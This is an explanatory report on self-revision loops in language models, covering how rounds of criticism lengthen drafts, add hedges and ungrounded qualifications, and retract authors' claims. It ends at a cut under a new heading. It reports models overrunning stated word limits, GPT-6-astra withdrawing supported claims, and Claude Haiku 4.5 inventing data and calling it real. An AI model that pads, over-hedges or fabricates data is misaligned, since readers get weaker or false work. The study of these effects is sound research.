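# Hedging, length and disclaimers in text that language models revise over several rounds of criticism

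## What is a self-revision loop, and what counts as drift?

In a self-revision loop, a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude writes a draft, receives criticism of it from a model, rewrites it, and repeats the cycle. Each round consists of one pass of criticism and one revision. The critic is the model, or the role that a prompt assigns to a model, that comments on the draft or scores it. The writer and critic may be the same model. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes such workflows as increasingly common. They are appealing because people also improve their drafts by rereading and correcting them. But a text can also drift, which means that it moves steadily in a direction nobody asked for, such as getting longer or more guarded from round to round while its facts stay the same. Distinguishing drift from real improvement requires careful definitions.

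### How the loop works

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) introduced what is still the usual reference point for self-revision loops in *SELF-REFINE*, a method that uses a single language model and three prompts. They tested it on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, so their scores are out of date. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the method the canonical example of correction by revision.

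1. The model receives the task, *x*, and writes a first draft, *y*₀.
2. A new call to the same model contains the task and the current draft, and nothing from earlier rounds. The model returns written comments, *fb*.
3. Another call contains the task together with every draft and every set of comments so far, the newest last. The model writes the next draft.
4. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when the comments contain an agreed signal such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds and kept the last draft.

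With ‖ for "joined to" and *M* for the model, the feedback and revision steps in round *t* are:

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

The writer's prompt includes all criticism from earlier rounds, but the critic is given each draft without that history, so its feedback in round three can be the opposite of its feedback in round one.

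The feedback prompt contains examples of comments that name a phrase to change and propose a concrete fix. For a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, the model comments that the loop is slow and suggests a formula, which the revision then uses. On the task of flipping the sentiment of a text, Madaan and colleagues measured a score of 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. On the task of making code faster, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

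The stopping rule also depends on the critic. On mathematics problems, 94% of ChatGPT's comments were that everything looked good, which left the writer nothing to fix. A critic told to list weaknesses has the opposite bias and will nearly always give the writer something to answer.

### Who does the criticising

Later results depend on where the criticism comes from, and three set-ups recur.

In a self-revision loop, the same model writes and criticises a text. Self-Refine works this way, and so do the review chains in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which were run on paragraphs from computer science papers. One prompt tells the model to act as a peer reviewer and list the paragraph's main weaknesses. A second tells it to revise the paragraph to address them without adding new results, analyses or citations. The next round reviews the new version, for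 three rounds in all. Unlike in Self-Refine, the revision prompt contains only the current paragraph and its review, and the critic cannot end the process early.

In other set-ups, a different model supplies the criticism. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had teams of models write business reports about laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. The experimenters filled these roles at random from a pool of five models, so the model that ordered a rewrite was usually not the one that did it. In half of the runs, the manager could send work back with binding instructions up to twice, while in the other half it could only comment.

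A second model does not automatically bring new information. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) separates feedback that a model generates on its own responses from feedback that draws on an outside source, such as a code executor, a search engine, a known answer or a stronger model. An earlier survey, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), counts any other trained model as an external source. For drift, it is more useful to ask whether the critic had anything to check the draft against. The critic in the laptop teams did, since it could compare claims with the stored product data. A different model that is given only the draft can offer just another opinion. *Cross-model peer revision*, one of the strategies in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), is a separate case because a model revises another model's answer without receiving any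 criticism.

The simplest set-up has no critic and only asks the model for something better. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran twelve turns on research ideas, code and mathematics with instructions such as "improve it", "make it better" and "refine it". From the second turn on, the prompt contained only the previous output and the instruction, so the model no longer had the original task or its limits, such as the 100 to 200 words requested for research ideas. Growth in length in this set-up is therefore partly due to a missing instruction, and it is not good evidence of what happens under criticism.

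### Four kinds of caution

Suppose a model has to write a paragraph from these invented notes. A town library began staying open until nine at the start of March. It recorded 1,200 visits in February and 1,500 in March, and most of the extra visits came after six. Each person who came through the gate counted as one visit. The gate counter failed on two days in March, and staff counted by hand on those days.

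- A *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers commitment to a claim: "The longer hours may have brought in new visitors."
- A *caveat* is a clause or sentence that limits a claim or names a condition on it: "The March total comes from the gate counter, except on two days."
- A *disclaimer* is a stock statement about the limits of the answer or the speaker: "I am an AI model, so please confirm these figures with the library."
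- An *ungrounded qualification* is a caveat or doubt that nothing in the material given to the writer supports: "Better weather could explain the rise." The notes do not mention the weather.

The kinds overlap (the weather sentence also contains a hedge), and researchers define them differently. In the rating prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026), "hedging" covers opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats, which are rated together on a scale from 1 to 5. A response can therefore score high even if it rarely uses words like "may".

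The definition of a disclaimer can greatly change how many a study finds. Across 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models, *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that 85% recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% said that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. This report counts both statements as disclaimers. Use of the second varied widely between models: 21 of the 41 included it in fewer than 2% of their answers, and Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that disclaimers in language models' answers to medical questions fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, but these figures may also depend on which statements it counted.

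### Measuring length and caution

Let *W*₀ be the number of words in the first draft and *W*ₜ the number after round *t*. The growth factor is

$$G_t = \frac{W_t}{W_0}$$

Javaji and colleagues use this ratio for ideas and mathematics, and count lines instead of words for code.

Hedge density separates hedging from length. If *h*ₜ is the number of hedges after round *t*,

$$H_t = 1000 \cdot \frac{h_t}{W_t}$$

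The count comes from a lexicon, a fixed list of words and phrases. Agachan and colleagues use 51 single words and 18 phrases, and match the phrases first so that "may be" does not also count as "may".

Ungrounded qualifications need a comparison with the source, which a word list cannot make. Liao and colleagues have a language model check every sentence against the material the writer had and give it one of seven labels. Three of these count as ungrounded: statements that the results do not show something, doubts that the source does not raise, and phrases that narrow a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. With *u*ₜ for the number of such sentences,

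$$R_t = 100 \cdot \frac{u_t}{W_t}$$

For a set of texts, they total the sentences and the words before dividing. In a test with planted sentences, the labelling model caught 97% of the ungrounded sentences and wrongly flagged 6% of the others.

### A constructed example

From the library notes, a model might write this first draft:

> In March, the town library began staying open until nine. Visits rose from 1,200 in February to 1,500, and most of the extra visits came after six. The longer hours probably drew in people who work during the day.

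The critic objects that the paragraph assumes a cause. In round one the model keeps the first two sentences and replaces the third:

> The longer hours may have drawn in people who work during the day, although better weather could also explain the rise. The figures suggest a link but do not establish a cause.

The critic then asks what counts as a visit, how reliable the count is and whether the result applies elsewhere. In round two the model keeps everything and adds:

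> A visit here means one person passing through the gate. The gate counter failed on two days in March, and staff counted visitors by hand on those days. Libraries in other towns might not see the same rise in visits.

| Measure | First draft | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Growth factor | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Hedges | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 25 | 50 | 40 |
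| Ungrounded qualifications | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | 0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Between the first and second rounds, both densities fall even though both counts rise. The model kept all its earlier caution and added forty words, mostly in plain statements, which lowered the densities. A reader of the whole paragraph still meets more qualifications than before.

The same thing happens with real models. In the review chains of Liao and colleagues, GPT-6-astra made 1.87 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words after round one and 1.67 after round three. The number per paragraph rose from 4.6 to 5.2 because the paragraphs grew by about a quarter. Reporting only the density would make it look as if the model had become less defensive.

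Hedging figures also depend on the choice of lexicon and measure, so they are comparable within a study but rarely between studies. Using the shorter list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which leaves out "suggest", would cut the library paragraph's density after round one from 50 to 33. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) uses 213 cues and reports the share of sentences with at least one cue instead of density.

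### The test for drift

A loop drifts when its text gets longer or more cautious over the rounds, though the task did not ask for this and the text becomes no more accurate or useful to readers. Extra text that helps solve the task is not drift, even if it takes much more compute to generate. When Javaji and colleagues told models to elaborate on each step of a mathematical solution, GPT-OSS-20B's text grew to 37.8 times its initial length, but the model solved 74% of the problems by the last turn. Elaboration was the only instruction under which success kept rising over more turns.

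The library paragraph is a mixed case. Its figures are correct in all three versions. The caveat about hand counting is based on the notes and might help someone who has to rely on the March total, but the notes don't mention the weather or the other towns. Readers have to judge whether that one useful caveat justifies sixty extra words, because none of the formulas above can determine this.

Some papers use the word "drift" differently. Javaji and colleagues report "drift from origin", the distance in meaning between the first output and a later one, which can be large when a model has found a better idea. Agachan and colleagues write that their loops show no drift, meaning that the content does not get progressively worse, although revision did increase hedging.

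### Why counting hedges is not enough

A text is calibrated when its expressed confidence matches how often its claims are true. Most of the claims it calls likely, for example, should turn out to be true. "The bridge may need repairs" is calibrated caution if an inspector has found cracks of uncertain depth. If the inspector found the bridge sound, the same sentence is evasive, or at best uninformative. Counting hedges with a lexicon gives a score of one in both cases, so the score can't distinguish caution from evasion.

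Removing a hedge can also make a text wrong. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026), drawing on the linguist Ken Hyland's studies of research articles, points out that "may", "suggests" or "is associated with" can be part of a claim's meaning, so deleting them changes the claim.

Lexicons make cruder mistakes too. They miss "The figures do not establish a cause", which contains no word from either list but is a stronger hedge than "may". They also count the "may" in "Visitors may borrow ten books", where it gives permission. The list from Agachan and colleagues ignores capital letters, so it counts the month of May as well.

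Models also do not reliably hedge where they are likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge carried some information. But three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and a three-level rating of how sure an answer sounded scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Hedge density could therefore rise because the model detected real weaknesses in its draft, or only because someone criticised the draft.

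Checking against the source only partly settles this. A careful reader may well agree that two monthly totals cannot establish a cause, but the sentence still counts as ungrounded because the label depends only on what the notes contain. In the review chains, doubts that the model raised in its own review count as ungrounded for the same reason. Agachan and colleagues state that their lexicon cannot tell calibrated uncertainty from evasion. They checked the laptop specifications with a script and had a panel of five models score each report for usefulness and clarity. They interpret the extra hedging as harm on the basis of the panel's scores.

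## Does the text get longer?

Text gets longer in most experiments, though some models cut it instead. The increases range from about a tenth to more than fortyfold. The largest come from runs with no critic, so criticism cannot be their cause. Those runs also started from short texts, and a ten-line program can grow fortyfold more easily than a report of several thousand words.

### Rewriting without a critic

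The twelve-turn runs of Javaji and colleagues show how far rewriting alone can stretch a text. They took 50 problems each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics and gave them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which newer models have since replaced. For code, where the growth factor counts lines, Claude Sonnet 4 produced these averages:

| Instruction | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | Turn 6 | Turn 8 | Turn 12 |
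|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refine it" | 1.6 | 10.7 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| "Make it better" | 2.5 | 26.1 | 47.7 | 47.3 | 43.7 |
| "Improve it" | 2.2 | 14.8 | 32.1 | 24.2 | 24.0 |
| Make it run faster | 1.2 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| Make it more readable | 1.4 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 9.8 |

Under the vague instructions, most of the growth came by turn 6. It may have levelled off partly because each output was limited to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Growth was much lower when the instruction set a definite goal, although the code still grew to ten times as many lines under an instruction to make it readable, which is odd. GPT-OSS-20B's code reached about 34 times its original length, while the code of GPT-3.5 and Llama ended at no more than about five times.

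The longer code was usually worse. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-20B had their highest pass rates on the first turn, before any revision, and Claude started at 90% in the runs with the speed instruction. By turn 4, both models' pass rates had often fallen close to zero, and Claude's code under the vague instructions was 11 to 26 times its first length. A Gemini model also rated how proportionate each program was to its problem on a scale from 1 to 10, and Claude's rating under the speed instruction fell from 9.3 to 2.4.

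The added length may not have broken the code, since GPT-3.5 and Llama also lost correctness early and did not recover, with far less growth. The more likely cause is that the models were no longer given the problem after the first turn, while the tests still required particular names and outputs. In one Llama run that Javaji and colleagues describe turn by turn, the fifth version failed because a function that the test needed was no longer defined, and the sixth failed because the model had left a block of quoted text unclosed. The other ten versions passed.

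Newer experiments find milder versions of the same decline. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), a test of code refinement in dialogue, models revise their code over nine further turns. The share of correct programs fell by between 19% (GPT-5 Nano) and 69% (Llama 3.1 8B). *SlopCodeBench* (2026) examines the length of code that agents (models that write and run programs with little supervision) produce as they keep building on their own earlier work. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the runs, mainly because the amount of duplicated structure nearly doubled. In one project, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. Some of this kind of growth is necessary because each checkpoint adds new work, but the duplication is harder to justify.

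Code can also get longer while still working. Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, ran 160 two-turn sessions in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a small data-checking program and then extended it. Nearly all the programs worked, whatever the prompt. Showing the model two short functions as examples of concise style made the first version shorter, but the code expanded in the second turn. Telling it to write the minimum code that works limited the length of both versions. The sessions had only two turns and no critic, but they separate length from correctness more clearly than the twelve-turn runs do.

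### When extra length goes with more correct answers

The mathematics runs of Javaji and colleagues point the other way. Here is what happened to Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 6.9% of the problems on the first turn, averaged over the instructions:

| Instruction | Growth factor at turn 12 | Problems solved at turn 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate on each step | 4.0 | about 82% |
| "Make it better" | 2.3 | about 44% |
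| "Improve it" | 2.0 | about 34% |
| "Refine it" | 1.9 | at most 16% |
| Give an alternative method | 1.3 | at most 22% |

Within this model, the instructions that produced the longest texts also produced the most correct answers, but this pattern did not hold across models. Under the elaboration instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's solutions grew 6.2-fold and 76% were correct at the end, slightly more than for GPT-OSS-20B, whose solutions grew 38-fold. Writing out the steps may well help a model find an error, but past some point the extra length did not improve accuracy.

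Llama's gain may be smaller than it appears. By turn 12 under the elaboration instruction, only about 1% of the two- and three-word phrases in its solutions were new, which makes it unlikely that it found many new answers in the last few turns. The marking was also less reliable than for code, where unit tests determined whether a program passed. Here, a Gemini model received all twelve attempts along with the reference solution and judged which answers matched.

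A model given vague instructions could lose a correct answer as well as find one. On one problem, Claude Sonnet 4, told to "improve it", started with the wrong threshold, found the right one at turn 3 and kept it until turn 6. At turn 7 it went back to the wrong threshold and defended it for the remaining six turns. By the end, its solutions under this instruction were on average 1.7 times their original length.

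The mathematics runs also contain the experiment's only clear case of shrinkage. When asked for an alternative method, GPT-3.5 ended with solutions 0.74 times as long as its first ones, plausibly because a different method can replace the old one instead of adding to it as an elaboration does.

For research ideas, length was almost unrelated to new content. When told to make an idea more novel and surprising, Llama ended with texts more than 16 times as long as its first, but only 8% of their phrases were new at the last turn. Claude's texts grew by a factor of 4.2, and 84% of their phrases were new. New content did not always improve the idea, however. In one run about ocean currents, Claude went from proposing swarms of tiny sensors to proposing organisms that sense the future, and the judge's feasibility score fell from 5 out of 10 to 1 within three turns.

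### What a critic with a rubric adds

Length also grows when a critic is present and the text is already long. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), models chose a dataset, wrote programs to download and analyse it, and wrote a paper about the results. A grader then scored the project on a 26-item rubric and commented on the weak items. The writer revised the project twice. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, served as writer and grader in every combination, with three runs per pair and 147 runs in all.

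Excluding code, the median paper had about 3,600 words in the first submission, 3,900 in the second and 4,300 in the third, an increase of 8% after one revision and 19% after two. The average score rose from 59% to 76%. The first revision added 13 points and the second added 5, so the median length grew more in the revision that improved the score less.

The rubric rewards some of this growth, so not all of it counts as drift. It gives up to ten points each for a data section that explains every variable, an in-depth appendix and a discussion that includes the work's weaknesses. Conciseness is only one of several qualities that share six points for prose. A grader who works through that list will mostly ask for additions, and the largest gains were in the marks for data, results and discussion.

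It is unclear whether the comments caused the growth. Alexander also had the writers revise twice with no feedback, but reports lengths only for the runs with feedback, so the two can't be compared on length. Given how much text grows when a model is simply told to improve it, some of the extra 700 words might have appeared anyway.

### Did the projects improve, or only their marks?

A rising score from the grader that wrote the comments is weak evidence of improvement, particularly when the writer also has the rubric. Alexander therefore had the other models mark the same work. The average mark from the six models that had not written a given project rose from 58% to 73% after two rounds of feedback, so the improvement was not just one grader's taste.

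However, much of it did not depend on feedback. Writers who revised twice with the same extra time but no comments reached 65%. Much of the gap between the two conditions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which often invented its data and then described them as real. It scored 8% without feedback and 45% with feedback, because the graders told it that it had broken a rule. Without Haiku 4.5 as a writer, the averages were 74% without feedback and 78% with it. Even after feedback, 10 of Haiku's 21 final submissions still did not analyse a downloaded dataset.

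Language models gave all these marks, using the same rubric. The only check that needs no model is whether the programs run and the paper compiles. Of the 147 projects, 107 (73%) worked at first submission and 116 (79%) at final submission. When writers revised without feedback, 80% of projects worked. Writers fixed more broken projects with feedback than without it, but they also broke more working ones, nearly all of them in sessions where the writer ran out of time or tool calls.

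Small gains in the score mean little. When the same grader marked the same final submission three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the changes in the third round were smaller than that variation.

Alexander took one final submission that had scored well, planted seven faults in it one at a time, and had every model grade each copy three times. The unchanged version averaged 95%. Inventing the data lowered the average to 14%, but putting a wrong main finding in the headline lowered it by only 3 points, as did including tests that checked nothing. This was only one submission, but it suggests that a paper can be wrong about its central result and still keep nearly all its marks. Among the real submissions, 64 of the 147 final papers or their accompanying files credited AI help to a developer other than the one whose model wrote them.

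The graders' scores improved, a few more projects ran, and real data replaced some of the invented data. But none of the measurements shows that the findings became more accurate in general, or that the extra words caused any of the gains.

### Overrunning a stated limit

One might suspect that texts grow because the model has lost sight of the task, as it did in the twelve-turn runs. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent (2026), in *Autoreason*, provide a useful check on this, since their prompts repeated the task at every pass. Their main interest is a method in which model judges can vote to keep the old draft. For comparison they ran four simpler loops for 15 passes each from the same first draft:

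- *Conservative* asked for minimal improvements and no new sections.
- *Improve this* contained only that request.
- *Harsh critic* told the model to evaluate the document critically and fix every weakness in the same step.
- *Critique-and-revise* had the model list specific weaknesses, then address each of them in a second step.

When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an open-ended business plan, the text had 2,225 words after 15 passes of critique and revision. In another run on the same task, the judges kept the 907-word first draft. If the two runs began with drafts of similar length, the loop made the text about two and a half times as long. After 75 more passes, the longer plan had grown only to 2,433 words, though an output limit of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words) left little room for more. A panel of seven model judges scored the version from pass 15 at 16 out of 21 and the version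 from pass 90 at only 11.

The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote three short documents with explicit word limits: 500 for a startup pitch, 600 for an incident report and 500 for a policy memo. Critique-and-revise took the pitch to 932 words. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent also give a range of 1,467 to 2,773 words for critique-and-revise and the harsh critic on these tasks. The pitch's 932 words fall outside that range, but all these counts are far over the limits, which were in the prompt at every pass. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent report such overruns only for these two loops, whose instructions ask for faults. The model judges ranked the two loops in the last two places on all three documents, and the conservative loop scored about twice as many points or more each time.

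This lengthening is closer to drift than anything in the data-science papers, because the task ruled out extra text and the judges rated the result lower. The judges were also models, however, and a human editor might have valued some of the additions.

### Cutting instead of adding

With Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and weaker model, the same kinds of loop made texts much shorter. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent give one example for each of three loops, each from a different task, alongside the length that Haiku reached on that task when a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 judges could reject a revision:

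| Loop and task | First draft | After 15 passes | Change | With judges who could reject revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-and-revise, policy memo | 331 words | 137 words | −59% | 407 words |
| Conservative, business plan | 205 words | 78 words | −62% | 388 words |
| Harsh critic, startup pitch | 345 words | 102 words | −70% | 476 words |

The word limits do not explain the cuts, since the pitch and the memo were already well under 500 words and the business plan had no such limit. The instruction does not explain them either, since a business plan lost more than half its words under a prompt to preserve what worked. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent think that Haiku deleted material because it could not detect whether a deletion made the text worse. That fits the last column, where texts grew instead of shrinking when the judges were better, but their experiment does not test the explanation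 directly. The judges may also prefer longer texts, which could account for some of the growth.

Shortening the text did not improve it here. On average, the judges ranked the results of all four loops below a single unrevised draft. Critique-and-revise averaged 16.3 points out of 42, compared with 33.7 for the unrevised draft. A loop can therefore gradually shorten a text as well as lengthen it, and a falling word count doesn't show that the text has become tighter.

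### What goes with growth and what goes with shrinkage

Whether the text gets longer depends most clearly on the model. Critique-and-revise lengthened documents by Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 but cut Haiku 3.5's policy memo by more than half. Weaker models can also add text. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly in both sets of experiments, yet its code and mathematics grew under every instruction that Javaji and colleagues tried. For models current in late 2026, the evidence so far points to growth. The data-science papers got longer, and the paragraphs that Liao and colleagues put through three rounds of self-review doubled or tripled in length.

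Instructions affect how much the length changes and sometimes whether the text grows or shrinks. Text tends to grow when a model is asked vaguely for improvement or told to find and fix weaknesses. GPT-3.5's mathematics became shorter when it was asked for a different method, which leaves less reason to keep the old text. Asking for less text can also work. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its code compact when told to, and the abstracts in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* settled when the model was asked to be concise.

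A word limit seems to restrain length only when something in the loop can reject a longer draft. Sonnet 4.6 exceeded the limit in loops where the prompt asked for faults, even though every prompt stated the limit. When judges chose between versions, its drafts of the 500-word pitch stayed between 480 and 694 words, compared with 1,895 to 2,700 on a task with no limit.

A text can change even when its length stays stable. The laptop reports that Agachan and colleagues studied became more hedged after binding revision but stayed about equally long, so a word count would not have shown the change.

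## Does the text get more hedged?

Text became more hedged in the two experiments that measured this most directly. Thousand-word laptop reports gained only about two hedges each when a manager ordered a rewrite. Paragraphs from research papers changed far more. In one round of self-review, recent GPT models roughly doubled a paragraph's length, added several qualifications and withdrew between a tenth and a quarter of its claims. Claude Opus 5.5 also added qualifications but withdrew very few claims. Models asked only to polish the text added almost no qualifications and withdrew almost no claims.

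### Laptop reports with and without ordered rewrites

To isolate the effect of letting a manager order a rewrite, Agachan and colleagues had two teams of models report on each of 43 gaming laptops sold on Amazon, all with the same graphics processor. For a given laptop, the same models filled the same roles in both teams and used the same data and tools. Only the manager's instructions differed. The five models in the pool were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3.

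In the *flat* teams, the manager could only comment, and the run ended after the work had passed once from researcher to critic. In the *hierarchical* teams, the manager read everything on file after each step and could order rewrites. Managers ordered rewrites in 32 of the 43 runs, and the writer produced a second draft in 31. The experiment therefore mostly compares unrevised reports with reports revised on a manager's orders. It can't show whether optional revision would have had the same effect.

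| Text | Number of texts | Hedges per 1,000 words | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat team, only draft | 43 | 3.30 | 1,036 |
| Hierarchical team, first draft | 43 | 3.57 | 1,005 |
| Hierarchical team, final report | 43 | 5.03 | 1,046 |
| Revised runs only, first draft | 31 | 3.50 | 1,000 |
| Revised runs only, second draft | 31 | 5.45 | 1,038 |

The hierarchical teams' final reports had a hedge density 53% higher than those of the flat teams, at nearly the same length. They averaged about six hedges per report, compared with about four for the flat teams. The increase came from ordinary words. Across all 43 reports, "possible" rose from 12 uses to 31, "may" from 13 to 29 and "suggests" from 7 to 20. "Likely", which expresses more confidence, barely changed (38 to 43).

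The change appeared after the order to revise. The hierarchical teams' first drafts did not differ detectably from the flat teams' reports in hedging, length or variety of vocabulary. In the 31 revised runs, the second draft had 1.95 more hedges per 1,000 words than the first and was 38 words longer.

The writers mostly kept the analysis, softened some of its claims and added some material at the end. In the median revision, 88% of the words in the new draft came from the old one in the same order, and even the most heavily revised draft kept about half.

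Revision had almost no room to improve factual accuracy, at least on the facts that Agachan and colleagues could check. Each laptop's listing gave five to seven specifications, such as memory, storage and price, and 85 of the 86 reports stated all of them correctly. The one error was in a hierarchical report. The hedges were presumably in the parts about causes and business strategy, whose accuracy nobody measured.

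The panel of five models scored the flat teams slightly higher. On a scale from 1 to 5, usefulness averaged 4.72 for the flat teams and 4.62 for the hierarchical ones, and conciseness averaged 4.18 and 3.98. The difference in conciseness remained after adjusting for length, which is consistent with the judges reacting to how the reports were phrased. Two human raters who compared 20 pairs showed no clear overall preference. They chose the flat report in 21 of 39 decisions, with one rater preferring it in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19. The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more tokens.

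### Why the drafts are better evidence than the number of loops

Among the hierarchical runs, each additional loop was associated with 1.74 more hedges per 1,000 words. There are three problems with concluding from this that each loop adds hedging.

The manager decided which work to send back, so the runs with many loops may have been different from the start. The flat teams' reports, which nobody revised, suggest that they were. These reports averaged 3.74 hedges per 1,000 words for the 32 laptops on which the hierarchical manager ordered at least one loop, and 2.00 for the other 11. Some laptops evidently led to more hedged writing even without revision, perhaps because their reviews were more mixed.

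The number of loops also doesn't match the number of rewrites, because the manager could send work back to the analyst or the critic instead of the writer. All 12 runs with one loop contain two drafts of the report, and so do 15 of the 17 runs with two loops.

Finally, the result is fragile. When Agachan and colleagues controlled for report length, the increase fell from 1.74 to 0.74 hedges per loop, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero in 43 runs. The decline in the panel's clarity marks is also fragile, since it halves from 0.14 points per loop without the three runs in which the manager asked for a third loop and the limit blocked it.

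Comparing the first and second drafts of the same report avoids most of this. The laptop, the data and the model in each role stay the same, and only the revision comes between the two texts. There is no sign that managers picked out unusually confident drafts for revision, which would then have looked more hedged after almost any rewrite. The first drafts in the revised runs had 3.50 hedges per 1,000 words, about the same as the 3.57 for all first drafts.

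No writer in the comparison revised a report without being criticised, so rewriting alone might have added some of the hedges. Agachan and colleagues also don't trace individual hedges to individual comments. The critic's checking tool could mark a claim as only partly verified, and softening such a claim could be sensible.

### Tracking what happens to an author's claims

*Writing for the Reviewer: Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, 2026), the source of the three-round review chains introduced earlier, also compares them with revision that involves no criticism. It uses 77 paragraphs, averaging 128 words, from 20 computer science papers. The papers all first appeared before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they were written without a chatbot's help. Each paragraph compares the work with earlier research, states its contributions, analyses results or discusses what they mean.

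Eight GPT versions, from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, and four models from other developers rewrote the paragraphs. Each model saw only the paragraph and a sentence about where in the paper it appeared. "Ungrounded" therefore means that the paragraph doesn't support a doubt, though the rest of the paper might.

The first of Liao's two measures is what the model added, based on the sentence labels described earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Flash assigns the labels without information about who wrote the text. The four labels that don't count as ungrounded are for limitations the source mentions, future work, claims and everything else.

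This scheme also counts a sentence as ungrounded when it faithfully paraphrases the authors' own statement that something has not been shown. Most of the qualifications in Grok 4.7's discussion paragraphs are of this kind. A second labelling model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the first on 97.2% of sentences, but most sentences are easy to label, and agreement corrected for chance was a more moderate 0.66 out of 1.

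The second measure is what happened to the authors' claims. The labelling model first lists the claims in the original paragraph, 482 in all, and then gives each one a status in the rewrite:

- *kept* or *strengthened*
- *weakened*, or *scoped* to the settings that the authors tested (together, *softened*)
- *retracted*, if the rewrite says that the claim is false, has not been shown or holds only in a narrower range
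- *dropped*, if it no longer appears

If several statuses apply to a claim, it gets the one that marks the largest change. In the first draft of the library paragraph, for example, the longer hours probably drew in people who work during the day. In the revision, they "may" have done so, which alone would count as weakened. But the revision also includes a statement that the figures do not establish a cause, so the claim would count as retracted.

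Weakened claims are hard to distinguish from retracted ones, and the retraction rates depend on who classifies them. Two other models that repeated the tracking found more retractions than DeepSeek did. Two doctoral students found fewer. In a sample of 58 claims, 46 of which the tracker had marked as retracted, they agreed on only 18 retractions. GPT-6-astra retracted the most claims according to all three models, so its top ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

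### One rewrite by each of twelve models

The standard prompt was an instruction to revise the paragraph "so that it holds up under peer review", with a note that the paper was going to a top conference. For comparison, the models also received a request to polish it. The authors' own paragraphs have 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words.

| Writer | Ungrounded per 100 words, polishing | Ungrounded per 100 words, peer review | Claims softened, peer review | Claims retracted, peer review |
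|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 14% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 15% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
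| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

When polishing text, every model used qualifications about as often as the original authors did. Under the peer-review prompt, qualifications became more common from one GPT version to the next, with a large jump at GPT-6-astra, which wrote about one for every hundred words. The oldest and newest versions also had different settings for how long they reasoned, but that can't explain the whole trend, because every version from GPT-5.1 onwards used the same high setting.

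Retraction follows a different pattern. The seven GPT versions before GPT-6-astra almost never retracted a claim after a single request, whereas GPT-6-astra retracted about one in thirteen. It retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analyse results. One paper had described a result as expected because the datasets were simpler, which made the important words easier to find. GPT-6-astra replaced this with a statement that the comparisons "do not establish that shorter inputs are inherently easier to interpret".

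Paragraphs that draw conclusions from experiments gained the most qualifications. GPT-6-astra added 1.30 per 100 words to the analysis of results and 1.32 to discussions, but only 0.32 to lists of contributions. Reviewers often attack conclusions drawn from experiments, but authors also have the most room to overstate them, so the added qualifications could be either evasive or justified.

### What the prompt has to mention

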